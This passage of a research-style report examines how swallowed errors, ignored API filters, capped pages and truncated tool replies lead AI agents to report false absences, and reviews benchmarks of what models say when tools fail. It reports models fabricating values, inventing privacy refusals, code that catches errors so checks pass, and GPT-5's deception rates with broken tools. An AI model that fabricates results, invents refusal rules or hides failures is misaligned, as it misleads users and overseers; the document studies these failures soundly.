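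A version that tolerates "no match" and still stops on an error takes a few more lines:

```bash
status=0
grep penicillin notes/4471.txt || status=$?
if [ "$status" -gt 1 ]; then
    echo "Search did not finish (status $status)"
    exit "$status"
fi
```

The test checks for a status greater than 1 because POSIX, the standard for Unix commands, requires only that errors return a status above 1. An older edition of the GNU manual, manpagez's *Exit Status* (2014), recommends this test over a check for exactly 2.

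A shell can also lose the exit status without `|| true`. In `grep penicillin notes/*.txt | head -5`, the `|` passes `grep`'s output to `head`, which prints the first five lines. By default, the shell keeps only `head`'s exit status.

With the `-q` option, `grep` suppresses its normal output and reports the result through its exit status. When it searches several files, the status is 0 if any file matches, even if another file caused an error. If no file matches, the status is 1 when `grep` could read all the files and 2 when it couldn't. The three statuses mean present, absent and unknown, and adding `|| true` to the command turns all of them into 0.

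### Ignored errors before agents

Programmers were discarding errors long before language models used tools. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 randomly sampled, user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five systems that store or process data across many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

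| Cause of catastrophic failure | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| Handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| Handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| Other faulty handling that simple tests would have exposed | 23% |
| Complex mistakes in error handling | 34% |
| Error handling not at fault | 8% |

The first five rows add up to 44 failures, or 92% of the catastrophic ones. In all 44, the software explicitly signalled an error that need not have been fatal, and the code that received the signal handled it badly. Among the other 150 failures, which were not catastrophic, 25% involved faulty error handling.

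One of the ignored errors destroyed data in HBase, a database that splits a section of a table when it grows too large. The program deleted its record of the old section, then tried to create the new ones, but a faulty file system caused an exception. The handler only wrote "split failed" to the log, so the old section was gone and the new ones didn't exist. The developers fixed this by retrying the split. In this case and all but one of the others, the developers had logged the error they ignored.

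This history is only partly relevant to agents, because just one of the 48 catastrophic failures showed up as an incorrect result. The rest were crashes, hangs, lost data and severe slowdowns. The study is good evidence that experienced programmers neglect error handlers, even in software that many companies depend on, but it doesn't show how often a neglected handler produces a false answer. The sample also leaves out errors that the code handled correctly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show what share of handlers are bad.

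### Why programmers write it, and when they are right

The usual motive is to keep the program running, as with the clinic's wrapper. Letting an error shut a program down can do more harm than the error itself. In one failure that Yuan and colleagues describe, a handler was supposed to stop a storage machine if it had the wrong software version. It also caught every other error, so a brief glitch in the central server brought down every storage machine in the cluster. A programmer who has been through such an outage has good reason to prefer a handler that returns something harmless.

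Java also encourages programmers to swallow errors. Its compiler rejects a program that doesn't deal with certain kinds of exception, and an empty handler is the quickest way to make the program compile.

Engineers may also suppress errors to keep logs tidy. When Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures, the median failure printed 824 log messages, which gives anyone reading the logs a reason to silence a few harmless ones. Customer demonstrations create a similar temptation, because an audience is more likely to notice an error message than an empty panel.

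Sometimes ignoring the error is the right decision. Suppose the clinic's records page includes a photograph of the patient. If the photo service is down, the page should appear without it, because nobody makes a medical decision based on a missing photograph. Yuan and colleagues allowed for legitimate cases when they built Aspirator, a program that searches code for bad error handlers. It accepts an empty handler if the next lines check whether the operation worked. In their tests, they also had it ignore errors during shutdown and every "file not found" exception, because the vast majority of those exceptions didn't indicate a true error.

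Whether a handler can safely return an empty value depends on how the caller interprets it, and an agent may interpret it differently from the code's earlier callers. Suppose a developer gives the clinic's assistant the photo function as a tool, and a receptionist asks whether patient 4471 has a photograph on file. If the lookup fails, the previously harmless handler returns an empty value, and the assistant can wrongly report that no photograph exists. Tool wrappers often reuse code written for web pages, so a handler that was right for years can become wrong once an agent calls it.

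### Code that language models write

Language models now write much new software, including, presumably, wrappers for other agents. *beware llms pathological guardrailing* argues that training has taught the models to swallow errors. During reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when its code passes certain checks, and code that catches an error and returns 0 may well pass where a crash would visibly fail. Parris's "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis" proposes much the same mechanism, in which human raters prefer a program that finishes to one that stops with an error. The explanation is plausible, but neither source tests it. Parris suggests a useful test for future work, comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback.

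There is better evidence on whether such code is common. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that five AI coding assistants had made in 6,299 public repositories. They ran code-checking programs on the affected files before and after each change and counted the problems that the change introduced. Handlers that catch too many kinds of exception were the commonest problem of all, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the problems in Python code. In one case Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added these lines to ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages:

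```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is missing, unreadable or damaged, the program continues as if no error had occurred. A commit fixed the handler within hours.

The total of 41,374 is based mainly on how much a handler catches rather than whether it swallows the error, so it could include broad handlers that properly report the failure in their reply. The study covers only AI-made commits, so it can't show whether people write fewer such handlers. These handlers belong to a wider class of problems that make code hard to maintain, and the same assistants removed slightly more of those problems than they introduced.

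Parris did compare agents' code with people's, using the AIRA scanner on 955 files from coding agents and 955 by human programmers. The files were matched by language and size, with at most four human files from any one repository. The scanner found 263 exception-handling failures in the agents' files, 42% more than the 185 in the human files. A separate check looked for functions whose null result could mean either "absent" or "failed", and its counts were nearly equal, at 30 for agents and 32 for humans. That check comes closest to the confusion between absent and unknown, although the clinic's wrapper would probably fall under exception handling. Parris is the sole author and also built the scanner, and matching by language and size doesn't ensure that the programs did similar work. The 42% figure is therefore not yet settled, and it would be worth having someone else repeat the comparison.

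An earlier study, *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025), found that models sometimes made the opposite mistake and left out error handling where file operations needed it. In an agent's tool, this can be less harmful than an overbroad handler, since an uncaught exception may still reach the model as an error message. The two findings are compatible, because a model can omit a handler in one place and write an overbroad one in another.

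Tests often miss bad error handlers because they never run those lines. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which lines of agent-written code a project's tests execute. In Python, the tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 lines in error-handling blocks. Coverage was generally poor, with 63.1% of simple assignments also missed, but it was worse for error handling. The Java figure is 86.0%, but it rests on only 43 lines. The ag 
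ents' files in Parris's comparison come from the same collection of agent-written changes, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Another option is to ask a model to review the code, but the evidence on this conflicts. A commenter on the LessWrong post reports that models often fail to follow an instruction against placeholder values at first, but can find and rewrite the offending code when told to check it again. Parris had one language model apply the scanner's checks to three files. In two of them, the model passed every check that the scanner had failed, seven in one file and eight in the other. The scanner can also be wrong, and three files is a small sample, so neither report establishes whether such a review works.

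## Successful-looking replies that leave data out

Some replies are wrong even though no error occurred, so fixing every exception handler in the clinic's wrapper would not correct them. Suppose the nurse asks how many patients have a penicillin allergy. The assistant requests `/patients/count?allergen=penicillin`, but the records service's filter is named `allergy_to`. Like many web services, this one ignores unrecognised parameters, so it counts every patient in the clinic and returns `{"count": 6200}` with status 200. The correct count is 310.

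The resulting false claim depends on whether the reply covers too many records or too few. Let *R* be the set of records that match the request, and *S* the set the reply covers.

- If *S* contains all of *R* and more, totals come out too high, and the reply may show records when no matching record exists (a false presence). An empty reply is still reliable, because if *S* is empty, so is *R*.
- If *S* contains only part of *R*, totals come out too low, and an empty reply may lead to a false absence. Any record that does appear is a genuine match.

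| Kind of reply | Example from the clinic | Usual false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored filter | The service doesn't know `allergen` and counts all patients | Total too high, false presence |
| Dropped filter value | The service knows the filter `since` but can't read the date `14/03/2026`, so it skips the filter | Total too high, false presence |
| Silently capped page | The assistant asks for 500 notes and gets 100 | False absence, total too low |
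| Omitted field | The wrapper returns each patient's name and age but not the allergies | False absence of whatever the field records |
| Truncated reply | The harness passes on only the first 6,000 characters | False absence, total too low |
| Rows hidden by permissions | The service leaves out psychiatric notes | False absence, total too low |

However, an omitted field can cause a false presence if it held a qualification, such as a note that a doctor later ruled out the allergy. Faults can also combine. If the service ignores the patient number and returns only the first 100 allergy entries for the whole clinic, the assistant may search them for patient 4471, find nothing and report no allergies. The ignored filter could not cause this false absence without the 100-entry limit.

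### Filters that have no effect

Dip and colleagues looked for such faults in 15 public research APIs. For each API, they sent a query with no filter, the same query with the correct filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. In NCBI's gene database, for example, the correct filter for human genes is `human[orgn]` inside the search term. One wrong version instead added `organism=human` as a separate parameter. If a wrong version returned exactly as many results as the unfiltered query, the API had ignored the filter.

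Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one wrong name, with status 200 and no warning. The other five returned an error. These are five of the ten:

| API | Count with the misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| Zenodo (research data) | 110,913 | 25,549 | 4.3 |
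| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

ChEMBL is the extreme case. For half of the ten APIs, the count was too large by a factor of less than five, and an error that size is harder to notice.

The researchers tested two other mistakes on 14 of the APIs. When they put a typo in the value of a valid filter, such as a bad year, three APIs ignored the filter without warning. When they asked for more records per page than the API allows, six returned a shorter page with no error. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault. One of these, ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry of medical studies, rejected wrong filter names and values but shortened the page without an error.

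Five other APIs applied the mistyped value as given, which usually produces zero results. Dip and colleagues class this as correct behaviour, which is literally true, since no record has that value. But an agent that made the typo would receive an empty result and might report that nothing exists. The figure of 11 therefore leaves out one of the more direct ways an agent can falsely conclude that data doesn't exist.

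The figure also measures how many services have at least one weak spot, not how often calls go wrong, and the researchers chose both the services and the mistakes. They also ran agents on nine of the APIs. Without SilentGuard, the researchers' own checking harness, seven open models answered 92.1% of questions correctly when the documentation was right, but reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs when the documentation gave one filter name slightly wrong. Ignored filters therefore seem to cause wrong answers mainly when an agent has been misled about the filter's name, for instance by outdated documentation.

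### Wrong words that match nothing

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues studied commercial services, where the same kind of mistake can produce either too many results or none. They made four calls to one service that searches for people by job:

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

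All four calls returned status 200. The service writes a range with a comma, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. The second call searched for `vice_president`, a term the service doesn't use, and found nobody. An agent could easily report that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third call returned the same count as the fourth, which shows that the service couldn't read the hyphenated range and skipped it.

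To sort such outcomes automatically, *SilentProbe* compares three calls. Call *C* is a basic query, *A* adds a valid value for one parameter, and *B* adds an altered version of that value. Write sig for the number of results together with a fingerprint of the first five rows. Then:

- if the service or an intermediary rejects *B*, the error is honest;
- if sig(*B*) = sig(*A*), the service understood the altered value;
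- if *B* is empty and *A* is not, the failure is a "silent empty";
- if sig(*B*) = sig(*C*), the service dropped the filter;
- in any other case, the service read the value as something else.

If sig(*A*) = sig(*C*), even the valid value makes no visible difference, so the method can't judge the parameter. This excluded 42 of 135 parameters, and the service may always ignore some of those 42.

The study scored 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. The outcome depended heavily on whether the vendor had stated a parameter's rule in the schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's inputs, or only in the documentation's prose. Excluding calls that the service understood anyway, all 111 calls that broke a schema rule produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed silently.

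This contrast is weaker evidence about vendors than it looks. The calls went through Monid, a company that resells access to many services, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. The vendors' servers might have handled those calls just as badly. Still, the practical conclusion holds. Software between the agent and the service can enforce a rule in a schema, whereas only the model can follow a rule in a sentence. In 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable rule. (The researchers are affiliated with Monid, which they disclose, and they tested only read-only calls costing two cents or less.)

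Twelve models then attempted ordinary tasks. One service's description of its `department` filter gave a single example, "executive", out of about 18 accepted terms. The models used a term the service doesn't accept in all 88 attempts. For two other filters, whose descriptions covered the vocabulary fully, they failed in 9 of 178 attempts. Adding the list of accepted terms to the `department` filter's schema cut its failures to 0 of 89. Differences between the models mattered little here, because without that list none of them could determine the vendor's vocabulary.

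In 94 test conversations, the last search returned no rows, although the true answers to questions such as how many engineers work at US companies ran into the millions. A separate judge model found that 41% of the final answers claimed there were none and 12% gave an invented figure. Most answers included some caution, but 26 of the 94 claimed there were none without any caution.

The models retried with another value in 11 conversations and never got a correct result. When searching for information security staff, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was `it`. One model searching for engineers dropped the filter altogether and got 42,619,384 rows. This avoided a false report that there were no engineers, but the model could then mistake the total for the number of engineers.

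A different failure appeared on a car-sales service. Its documentation read "used or new", but the service also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got back plausible listings of the wrong kind. Li and colleagues call this a "semantic downgrade". Comparing *A*, *B* and *C* can't detect it because the call is valid and the service answers it correctly, so only someone who knows what the user asked for can see the mistake.

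### Short pages and truncated replies

A capped page does no harm if the agent requests the next one. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined session logs from software that connects coding agents to seven outside services. They found no case in which an agent requested a second chunk after a reply too long for its budget. The logs come from one deployment, and they say nobody has verified the finding elsewhere.

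Agents can also respond to a cut by asking a narrower question. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that 76.9% of next actions narrowed the query when guidance accompanied the cut, compared with 44.0% when it did not. Some harnesses refuse an oversized reply outright and return an error, so the agent gets no data but can tell that it is missing. Xpoz's help page *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* reproduces one such error from Anthropic's coding agent, for a reply of 25,013 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text for models) against a limit of 25,000. The error message recommends paging or filtering.

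Other harnesses truncate tool results and continue. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from records of Linux operating system activity. Its harness kept the first 6,000 characters of each tool result and discarded the rest. Over 720 runs, it truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results, even though the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window.

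Such a cut removes the end of the result. The tool always listed its fields in the same order, so when results were cut, an earlier list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a later one in only 4.7%. In one production recording, the model would have received 30 of the 118 records in the earlier list and none of the 128 in the later one.

The same could happen in the clinic if the service lists a patient's visits before the allergies. A healthy patient's record would fit within the limit, but the reply for a patient with years of visits would leave out the allergy list. Such patients may well be more likely to have an allergy on file.

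It is less clear how often such cuts cause wrong answers. When Sehgal and colleagues restored the faulty cut in a controlled test, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with complete results. With the cut, it made 28% more tool calls because it had to find the evidence by another route. On the production recording, where the culprit was harder to find elsewhere, the agent succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and 0 of 5 with the cut. These results suggest the cut does real harm, but 11 runs are too few to confirm it.

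The same researchers also examined current releases of seven agent frameworks and found two general-purpose functions that cut text by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any text over 20,000 characters.

### Fields lost on the way to the agent

Singh and colleagues traced omissions through ToolUniverse, the collection of scientific tools. They distinguish seven ways a reply can go wrong. The database may lack the information. The API may lack a function or offer only part of it, and the wrapper may do the same. The agent may be unable to use the output, or may misread it.

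A language model compared each tool's documentation, website, API and reported bugs, and listed suspected failures. The researchers turned these into test questions, had an agent answer them through ToolUniverse, and checked the outcomes by hand for 15 databases. In 198 test cases, they confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose at the API and 25 in the wrapper. The most common problem, missing data or fields, occurred 38 times.

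ClinVar is a public archive of reports on genetic variants and disease. Laboratories submit their own assessments of a variant, but only some of these count towards ClinVar's overall classification. The website marks each submission "C" or "N" to show whether it contributes. The API supplies the same information, but the ToolUniverse wrapper drops it. As a result, an agent that reads a submission calling a variant harmful can't tell whether that submission counted, and may wrongly present it as support for the overall classification.

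For ClinicalTrials.gov, by contrast, the tool left out a clear negative. The website states "No Results Posted" for some studies, but the tool returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes without that statement. The agent could not tell from the empty list whether a study had no posted results or the lookup had failed.

The agent's own choice of search term also created a risk of falsely reporting that the same registry held no matching studies. Asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", meaning breaches of a US law on reporting trial results, the agent searched for the whole phrase instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got no results.

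Every test targeted a suspected fault, so the 91 failures out of 198 measure how often the suspicions were right, not how common such faults are. This holds however the 15 databases studied in detail were chosen from the initial random sample of 63. Singh and colleagues report choosing them because they had found documented candidate failures to investigate, but elsewhere the paper describes them as randomly selected. The division between API and wrapper failures is also approximate. For instance, the paper assigns the missing "No Results Posted" notice to the API but describes the wrapper as causing it.

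### The case for lenient services

Ignoring unknown parameters is defensible because it lets a program written for a newer version of a service keep working on an older one. Human developers can also see their mistakes. A chemist who expects a few thousand molecules from ChEMBL and gets 2.9 million will look up the filter's name and fix the program once.

This works if somebody looks at the result and the error is large enough to see. It would probably fail on iNaturalist, where a count of 18,185 sightings looks as plausible as 11,212. It also fails when a program runs unattended after the service has renamed a filter. Leniency therefore caused problems before agents existed, though developers could catch the worst cases while writing the code.

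An agent writes a new request for each question, so it can get a name wrong at any time, and the user usually sees only the finished sentence. A person using the website may also have information that the agent lacks, such as ClinVar's "C" and "N" marks. Anhaia argues in *Tool-Result Truncation*, a blog post for developers, that a person would notice a reply that breaks off after `"customer_name":`, while a model has to be told to check. The post offers no measurements, and a capable model might well detect broken text. But an ignored filter or a capped page leaves the text intact, so there is no break for a person or a model to detect.

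Strictness can also be inconvenient if the error message is vague. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all 14 rejections from the vendors themselves read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so a developer would have to guess what was wrong. All 113 rejections from Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values. Such a message is more convenient for a developer than a wrong count, and an agent can act on it too. A service that has to tolerate unknown parameters to support older programs could still list the ignored ones in its reply.

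## What models report when a tool returns nothing usable

An ignored filter still gives the agent some data, but many failed calls return only an empty list, a null, an error message or a placeholder such as `[REDACTED]`. Two studies from 2026 tested what models tell the user when this happens, using *fault injection*, which means making a tool fail on purpose in a known way. One found that 14.10% of the answers misled the user, and the other reported a fabrication rate of 56.6%.

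### A benchmark of failed lookups

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 test items for fictional internal systems in 16 fields, including banking, stock control, flights and medical results. Each item asks for an exact value, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The accounts and patients are invented, so the model can't know the value from its training and can only get it from the tool, which always fails.

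The harness forced the model to call the tool on its first turn, allowed further calls on the next two turns, and then blocked them. Every call returned the same unusable reply, so the model had to answer without the value.

A larger model then acted as judge. It read the question, the tool's reply, the answer and the tool's declared purpose, and chose one of four labels. Suppose the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns `#Zx!!` with the status `ok`:

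| Label | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the true reason | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances." |
| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." |
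| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |

The second answer is false because the tool is designed to look up balances. Fabrication also includes repeating the damaged text as if it were the balance, and reading missing data as zero or "none". The study's main measure, the dishonest rate, is the share of answers that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. "Dishonest" here describes what the user reads and doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive.

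The main analysis covers 688 of the 1,024 items. In the other 336, the question was outside the tool's declared purpose, so a reply that the model couldn't look up the answer was accurate. The judge still tended to label these replies as unfaithful refusals. A human annotator checked ten such labels and rejected all ten.

### Declared and undeclared failures

Most of the runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a prompt like one a company might deploy, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of answers were dishonest. That is 97 of 688, and all but one were fabrications. A neutral prompt without that instruction gave 10.17%. The rates varied widely by type of failure, with 86 answers for each type under each prompt:

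| Failure | What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Unreadable text in place of the value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | A reply without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty | No usable data, such as a null | 5.8% | 8.1% |
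| Truncated | A reply that breaks off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | `status: error` and an error code | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | `status: error` after the time limit | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The last two rows are signalled failures, and under the deployment prompt the model reported all 172 of them honestly. The other six types arrived with the status `ok`, and 18.8% of the answers to them were dishonest. If the clinic's wrapper had passed the timeout on, a model like this one would very probably have told the nurse that the lookup had failed.

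Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's reply declares the failure. But the reply's content also seems to matter a good deal, since the rate for undeclared failures ranges from 3.5% to 45.3% in their table. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the error mark. For example, no item pairs `[REDACTED]` with `status: error`, so part of the difference between declared and undeclared failures could come from having a placeholder where the value should be.

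The 45.3% figure also combines answers that could do very different amounts of harm. "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but readers can see that the number is missing, whereas they can't tell from "The current balance is $4,182.30" that the number is invented. The rates by failure type don't separate repeated placeholders from invented values, so the failure type with the highest rate isn't necessarily the one with the most dangerous answers.

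For empty replies, the closest match to the clinic's `[]`, 7 of 86 answers were dishonest.

### Prompts from agent frameworks

Developers often build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness that comes with its own standing instructions for the model. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none of them specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They ran three of the nine:

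| Prompt | Method | Answers | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Live tool calls | 688 | 10.17% |
| Deployment | Live tool calls | 688 | 14.10% |
| Deployment, stricter wording | Live tool calls | 688 | 12.06% |
| smolagents | Live tool calls | 688 | 12.06% |
| LlamaIndex | Replay of a single turn | 1,014 | 13.41% |
| CrewAI | Replay of a single turn | 2,550 | 24.67% |

CrewAI's prompt contains the strongest instruction to finish with an answer, which may explain its high rate. But the last two rows come from a different method that also included the 336 items left out of the main analysis, so they can't be ranked against the first four. Even within those four, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (5.9% to 15.1% for the neutral prompt and 8.1% to 20.8% for the deployment prompt). The evidence that none of the prompts eliminated the problem is stronger than the evidence for any ranking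 of them. Adding an instruction to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded reduced the rate to below 1%. A later section examines this remedy.

The 14.10% figure also depends on the mix of failures. The benchmark contains equal numbers of all eight types, which no real service would produce. If nine in ten of a service's failures were timeouts and the rest were redactions, the same model would give a dishonest answer about 4.5% of the time.

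Three other models, tested on fewer prompts, also fabricated more often under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. This suggests that the pattern isn't specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the exact rates may be. The smaller models had higher rates overall.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as the main model, and language models are known to favour text that resembles their own. One person checked 30 of its labels and agreed with 94.4% of those on items in the main analysis. That is reassuring, but 30 labels is a small sample for a study with thousands of answers. The judge applied the hedged label to only one of 5,111 responses. When these models passed on a bad value, they almost never warned the user.

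### Empty replies to office requests

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, a separate study from the ToolUniverse audit by Singh and colleagues, gave agents 30 routine office requests and 12 simulated tools. The tools covered customer profiles, staff records, accounts, contracts, medical records and similar data. Each tool returned one of four replies, all with the success code 200:

| Failure | Reply |
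|---|---|
| Empty list | `{"status": 200, "data": []}` |
| Null | `{"status": 200, "data": null}` |
| Malformed | `{"status": 200, "message": "errorcode_x74"}` |
| Truncated | `{"status": 200, "data": [{"id": "rec_001"}]}` |

Four models each ran every combination, for a total of 480 runs. Singh excluded 84 runs that ended in an error, 81 of them from the two Llama models, which often got stuck retrying after the unfamiliar error code. A judge model classed 56.6% of the remaining 396 as fabrications and 43.2% as honest. The fabrication rate was 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 55.0% for GPT-4o and 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four.

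All four models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that companies use in late 2026. Singh chose the four because they were cheap to run and gave repeatable results, and says the next step is to test current models.

### Invented privacy refusals

One of the 396 answers was an unfaithful refusal, which Singh defines as refusing on the basis of a policy, privacy, legal or authorisation rule that doesn't exist. Singh then repeated the experiment with a longer prompt that told the model to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. Unfaithful refusals rose from 0.25% to 3.95% (15 of 380 answers).

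One request was for a patient's allergy history. The tool returned nothing usable, and the model replied that it couldn't access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols". In a clinic, that reply would send a nurse to ask about her access rights. The engineers might never hear that the records service was down, because a privacy refusal looks like the system working as intended. The reply is still less dangerous than "no known drug allergies", because the nurse would know that she didn't have the allergy history.

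The increase is concentrated in a few requests. Nine of the 15 refusals involved the medical-records tool, and none involved the financial or stock tools. Only two of the 30 requests used the medical-records tool, which makes at most 32 runs across four models and four failures. At least 28% of those runs therefore ended in an invented refusal, compared with an average of 3.95%. The overall result is less certain than it looks because Singh's significance test treats the runs as independent, while many of the refusals are answers to the same two questions. The headline 15.6-fold increase also compares 15 cases with only one.

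It's debatable whether all 15 refusals were unfaithful. Most people consider medical records confidential, and the longer prompt told the model not to share confidential information. A model that applied this to an allergy history was arguably following a rule rather than inventing one. Singh replies that no policy in the system restricted these particular records, and that the models made up the rule's application to them. The stronger objection is that the refusals give the wrong cause. The model had already called the tool and received nothing, so privacy wasn't why the user got no answer.

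Sethi and colleagues didn't find the same trend. Unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74% of answers on their main items and were more common under the neutral prompt than under the deployment prompt. But neither prompt contained safety language, so the two studies don't conflict on this point.

### Why one study found four times as much

Declared failures explain only a small part of the gap between 14.10% and 56.6%. They made up a quarter of Sethi and colleagues' items and none of Singh's, but leaving them out raises the first figure only to 18.8%.

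The gap widens when the failures are matched more closely. Singh's tools returned empty, null, malformed or truncated replies, but never a redacted, corrupted or stale value. The nearest equivalents in Sethi and colleagues' table are the empty, wrong-structure and truncated rows, which together had 22 dishonest answers in 258, or 8.5%. Singh's rate for roughly similar failures is more than six times as high.

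The age of the models probably explains some of this, and the definitions probably explain a good deal as well. In one of Singh's published examples, the user asked for a customer's profile and the tool returned a null. The model answered that there seemed to be no profile data available for that customer, and the judge marked this as a fabrication. In another example, the tool also returned a null, but the model said that it had been unable to retrieve the profile, and that the data might not be available or the ID might be wrong. The judge marked this as honest. These verdicts match the judge's instructions, which list "the tool returned no data" as an honest answer and "no transactions found", stated as a real result, as a fabrication.

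Sethi and colleagues also count "none" as a fabrication when the model infers it from missing data, but it is rarely a natural answer to their questions, which ask for exact values such as a bank balance. A model that finds no data will more naturally say that it can't give the balance because the query returned nothing, which counts as an honest report. Many of Singh's requests are for lists, such as a customer's orders or an account's transactions. Three others ask directly whether something exists, such as whether a customer had any returns last year, and "no" is the obvious reply when the tool returns an empty list.

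How much each factor contributes is unknown. Having one judge apply both sets of labels to both sets of answers would be a fairly easy way to find out.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni) uses the label "Output-Fabrication" in a different sense, for a test of 1,000 tasks where the tools do return values and the model has to use them. The best of 19 models used its tools correctly in 86.33% of cases. A fabrication rate from that test would measure whether models use good data when they receive it, so it can't be compared with either figure above.

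### The allergy question under both definitions

Neither definition allows for the possibility that an empty list is a true negative. The table applies both definitions to the clinic's Monday and Tuesday lookups, each of which returned `[]`.

| Answer to the nurse | Sethi and colleagues | Singh | Monday: search finished | Tuesday: search failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient has no allergies on file." | Fabrication | Fabrication | Correct | False absence |
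| "There is no allergy data available for this patient." | Probably honest | Fabrication | Correct | Misleading if the nurse takes it to mean "none" |
| "The lookup returned no data." | Honest | Honest | Correct | Correct, but doesn't mention the failure |
| "I can't show medical records for privacy reasons." | Unfaithful refusal | Unfaithful refusal | False | False |

The first answer is right on Monday, but it counts as a fabrication under both definitions because the researchers in both studies assume that the tool has failed. That is true in their experiments, where they broke the tools themselves, but the model has no way of knowing it. One of Sethi and colleagues' empty replies may even carry the message "Query executed, no rows returned". If a model takes this to mean that the system holds no such record, the error is in the reply, not in how the model read it.

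There is still a good argument for the strict definition. An empty list with a success code doesn't prove that a search ran, so a careful assistant would tell the nurse what it received rather than what it inferred. "The lookup returned no data" is true whether the search found nothing or failed. That caution is worth having if the clinic's tools fail often. But if they almost never fail, the nurse gets a vaguer answer hundreds of times for every false absence it prevents, and she may stop noticing the wording. Either way, the strict definition measures whether a model goes beyond the text it received, and reporting a false absence is only one way to do that.

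### What a fair test of false absence would need

The main gap in both studies is that they include no successful searches. Suppose a test contains 100 failed lookups and 100 that finished without finding anything, and all 200 return `[]`. One model always answers "none on file", and another always answers "I could not determine that". On the failed lookups alone, as in the two studies, the first model scores 100% fabrication and the second scores 0%. Over all 200, each is wrong 100 times. A test of only failed lookups can't distinguish an honest model from one that reports a failure whatever the tool returns.

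A fair test would therefore cross two conditions, whether the record exists and whether the search finished:

| | Search finished | Search failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Record exists** | Should report it | Should say it couldn't check |
| **No record** | Should say none is on file | Should say it couldn't check |

It would also need two versions of the failed searches. In one, the reply contains some sign of the failure, such as an error flag or a note that the search stopped early. This version tests the model, because a good model can get every cell right. In the other, the reply is identical to a true empty result, so the score reflects the tool's design rather than the model.

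The test questions should ask whether something exists, and the scoring should separate "none on file" from "the lookup returned nothing", because only the first means that no record exists. The test should also report separately how often the model wrongly says that something doesn't exist and how often it fails to report a real absence, since a single score would hide a reduction in one error that increased the other.

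The *SilentProbe* conversations in the previous section were a partial test. "There are none" was certainly wrong in them, but they included no searches whose correct answer was zero, so they couldn't show how often the same models would treat a true negative as doubtful.

### Developers' tests with broken tools

Companies that build models also test them with broken tools and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. In its card for GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI reported a deception rate of 11% on browsing tasks with broken tools, compared with 61% for its earlier model o3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by disabling tools or making them return error codes, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The 11% rate therefore shows that such training works on the failures it targets, but not how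 far the effect extends to other failures.

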